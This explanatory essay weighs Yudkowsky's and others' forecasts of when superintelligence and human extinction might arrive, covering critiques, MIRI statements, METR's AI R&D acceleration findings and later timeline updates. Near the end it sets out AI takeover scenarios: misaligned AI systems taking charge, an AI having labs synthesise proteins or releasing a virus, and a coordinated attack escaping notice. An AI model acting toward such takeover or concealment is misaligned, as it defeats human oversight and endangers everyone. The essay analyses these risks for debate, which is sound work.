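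Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected these forecasts to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He also cited a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a small team with a few deep insights would write an AI that could reprogram itself, without needing much computing power. AI has since advanced by using enormous computing power and data. Yudkowsky seems to have given up the picture by 2024, when he told Lamont to imagine a great many boxes.

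Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference, but he still thought Yudkowsky was biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. One AI safety researcher replied that for anyone who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and take his general view of the problem very seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities.

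On the five-year estimate, Garfinkel's argument is stronger than the defence of Yudkowsky, which is that he notices important questions before other people do. That is no reason to trust him on a date. But two predictions from around the age of 20 that gave the wrong dates, one of them for a different technology, don't show how many years to add to a guess he made at 44. He has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, though Garfinkel says his account of those mistakes mostly covers why he took so long to see the danger of AI, not his forecasting.

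### Why he avoided naming a year

By 2021 Yudkowsky had become wary of dates. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he attacked a report that Ajeya Cotra had written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

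Yudkowsky thought such a calculation revealed very little about when AGI would arrive. He believed people can often foresee a technology but almost never get its timing right, "not until things are 2 years out, and often not even then". He had avoided turning his own intuitions into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be worse than the intuitions. Still, he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050", and he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

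Lamont met the same reluctance in 2024. Yudkowsky had come closer to giving a median at least once. Astral Codex Ten notes that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The start of 2030 was six years away when he spoke to Lamont, so "more like five years than 50" was not a new view.

His criticism of Cotra has held up only in part. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that AI has improved mainly through more computing power, much as her method assumed, though her forecast was still wrong. Yudkowsky was probably too quick to dismiss her method, but if superintelligence arrives in the next few years, he will have been right that her median was too late.

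### From ChatGPT to October 2026

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky tried to pour "cold water" on the excitement in a Twitter post. He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI and that the rest would take "surprisingly long". Parents conceiving that day, he wrote, might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child conceived that month would have been born around September 2023 and would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029. He meant this forecast to be reassuring, but it ends at about the same time as five years from January 2024.

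His interviews and talks in 2023 were no more hopeful, but they included fewer numbers. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked what advice he had for young people, and Yudkowsky answered, "Don't expect it to be a long life." In a TED talk released that July, he said that nobody knows how to calculate when AI will become smarter than humanity. His "wild guess" was that it would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers, the 2017 design on which ChatGPT is based. Counting breakthroughs instead of years fits his view that the date can't be known, but it makes the guess very hard to check, because no one knows how long the next breakthrough will take.

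After the feature came out, MIRI repeated that guess in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, a page it wrote in late 2024 or later. MIRI explains there that no sophisticated formal method exists for calculating a year. It recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and that they flew two years later. MIRI would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than 20 years away.

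*The Problem*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote and MIRI published in 2025, gives a similar range. Bensinger and colleagues would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, but give no date for it. Their low end is about the same as the one Yudkowsky gave Lamont. Their high end is twice as long, but the two are hard to compare because Yudkowsky said 10 years was possible, while Bensinger and colleagues said 20 would surprise them.

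In October 2026, a podcast host asked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whether he put the chance that humans would be gone in 10 years above 50%. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thought humanity more likely than not had less than a decade left. This is Soares's own estimate, not Yudkowsky's, and unlike the remark to Lamont, it has a probability and a deadline, October 2036. Soares also said he had paid nothing into his retirement account for about 10 years. This is good evidence that he believes his estimate, but it doesn't support the estimate itself.

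### Does a moratorium need short timelines?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain in their book how anyone would build superintelligence. Two commenters then disagreed over whether Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a worldwide moratorium also depends on when superintelligence might arrive.

One commenter argued that a moratorium makes sense only if the danger is both likely and near, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would not be asking for one if they thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the next few decades. The commenter also thought that preparing just in case wouldn't help, because nobody can make a technology safer before knowing how it will work. The same commenter attributed to Yudkowsky a 99.5% chance of extinction "well before 2050". That seems to combine two separate statements, since Yudkowsky used the phrase "well before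 2050" in 2021 for his median, which leaves half the probability for later.

The other commenter replied that the book is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. Timelines of five to 50 years are now so common that the authors can take them as a starting point. The book's accompanying draft treaty restricts only AI research aimed at superintelligence. Governments already restrict other research that endangers bystanders, such as work on nuclear weapons and human cloning.

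Each of them is partly right. A ban makes little sense if superintelligence is centuries away, but supporting one doesn't require a median estimate of five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty would take ten years to negotiate, that superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in that time, and that it would be 90% likely to kill everyone. Waiting for the treaty would then carry an 18% risk of extinction, even though superintelligence would probably not arrive within the decade. Short timelines matter more to the demand that development stop immediately. MIRI also argues against waiting because the date will probably stay unclear until superintelligence is imminent or already exists.

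### What survival so far can show

Humanity has survived the 2.8 years since the Guardian published the feature. How much this counts against Yudkowsky's estimate depends on how he would have spread his probabilities over time, which he did not say. The following calculation is only an illustration, and its assumptions are not his.

Suppose that "two years" and "10" mark an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the end comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. Suppose also that the probabilities follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a ratio scale, so that half the median and twice the median are equally far from the middle. The median is then the square root of 2 × 10, or about 4.5 years. Ten years is 2.24 times the median, and the top tenth of a bell curve begins 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.87. The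 2.8 years that have passed are about 0.75 standard deviations below the median, so under these assumptions there was about a 23% chance that the end would have come by now.

On these assumptions, Yudkowsky would have given humanity a 77% chance of surviving until now. A forecaster with a median of 50 years and the same spread would have put it at almost exactly 100%. Survival therefore favours the slower forecast by about 1.3 to 1, which is weak evidence. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the slower one by 56 to 44. If humanity survives, the ratio would reach two to one in August 2028 and about 10 to one in February 2034. The two years given in some headlines ended in February 2026, but in this example Yudkowsky would have put the chance of extinction by then at only 10%.

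A forecast of extinction is also flawed as a test, because people could only ever see it fail. Milestones that would come before any extinction are more useful, because people can check whether they happen.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within "six months" usually took six to 18. These results mildly favor people who expected fast progress in 2024, including Yudkowsky, but he named too few milestones for anyone to score him in the same way.

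### The milestones of November 2026

MIRI expects AI to improve very rapidly once it can do enough of the research that improves AI, because each advance would then speed up the next. METR, an independent evaluator, has looked for the start of that process at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

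The figure of two is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

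Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report. They calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

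In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves over many orders of magnitude while the supply of chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

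Given that humanity has survived until now, the lognormal example implies about a 42% chance of extinction before 2029, which is between Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's. But their figures are for the arrival of very capable AI rather than extinction. When Patel described Kokotajlo as expecting AI to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He does not think it likely that everyone will be dead in a couple of years, but he thinks AI systems with the wrong goals will probably be in charge by then unless the companies slow down substantially. Mowshowitz likewise separates the time until AI reaches a given capability from the times until AI takes over, humans can no longer change the outcome, and everyone is dead.

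### From faster research to extinction

Two objections from the same month challenge the steps between METR's finding and a remaining timeline of a few years. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. His main point in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* is that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that is superb at research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. People with short and long timelines disagree most about this step, and METR's findings give those who already expected progress to stall there no reason to change their minds.

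Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the main cause, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments, which a sensible company would increase as its researchers became more productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made them even seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its latest models instead of an older one, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He estimates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

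Tadepalli's argument is strong against superintelligence arriving in 2027 but weaker against Yudkowsky's estimate, which runs to early 2034. Even if the missing data took five years to collect, superintelligence would arrive within that range.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but disputes the scenarios in which it drives humans extinct. He complains that these scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligence kills everyone in 2030, once its factories and solar panels have spread so far that humans are in the way. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take much longer, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global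 attack without being noticed. He also rejects the comparison with chess, in which the stronger player always finds a way to win. Soares had used the same comparison a few weeks earlier, when he said he was sure that Magnus Carlsen would beat him but didn't know which piece would deliver checkmate.

Kaveh's point about materials is strongest against scenarios that require a large industrial base before anyone dies. It matters less for the attack Yudkowsky described in TIME, where an AI gets existing laboratories to make proteins for it, or for the virus in his book with Soares. Either attack would still have to escape notice and reach everyone. If Kaveh is right, superintelligence could arrive on Yudkowsky's schedule and people could still be alive decades later.
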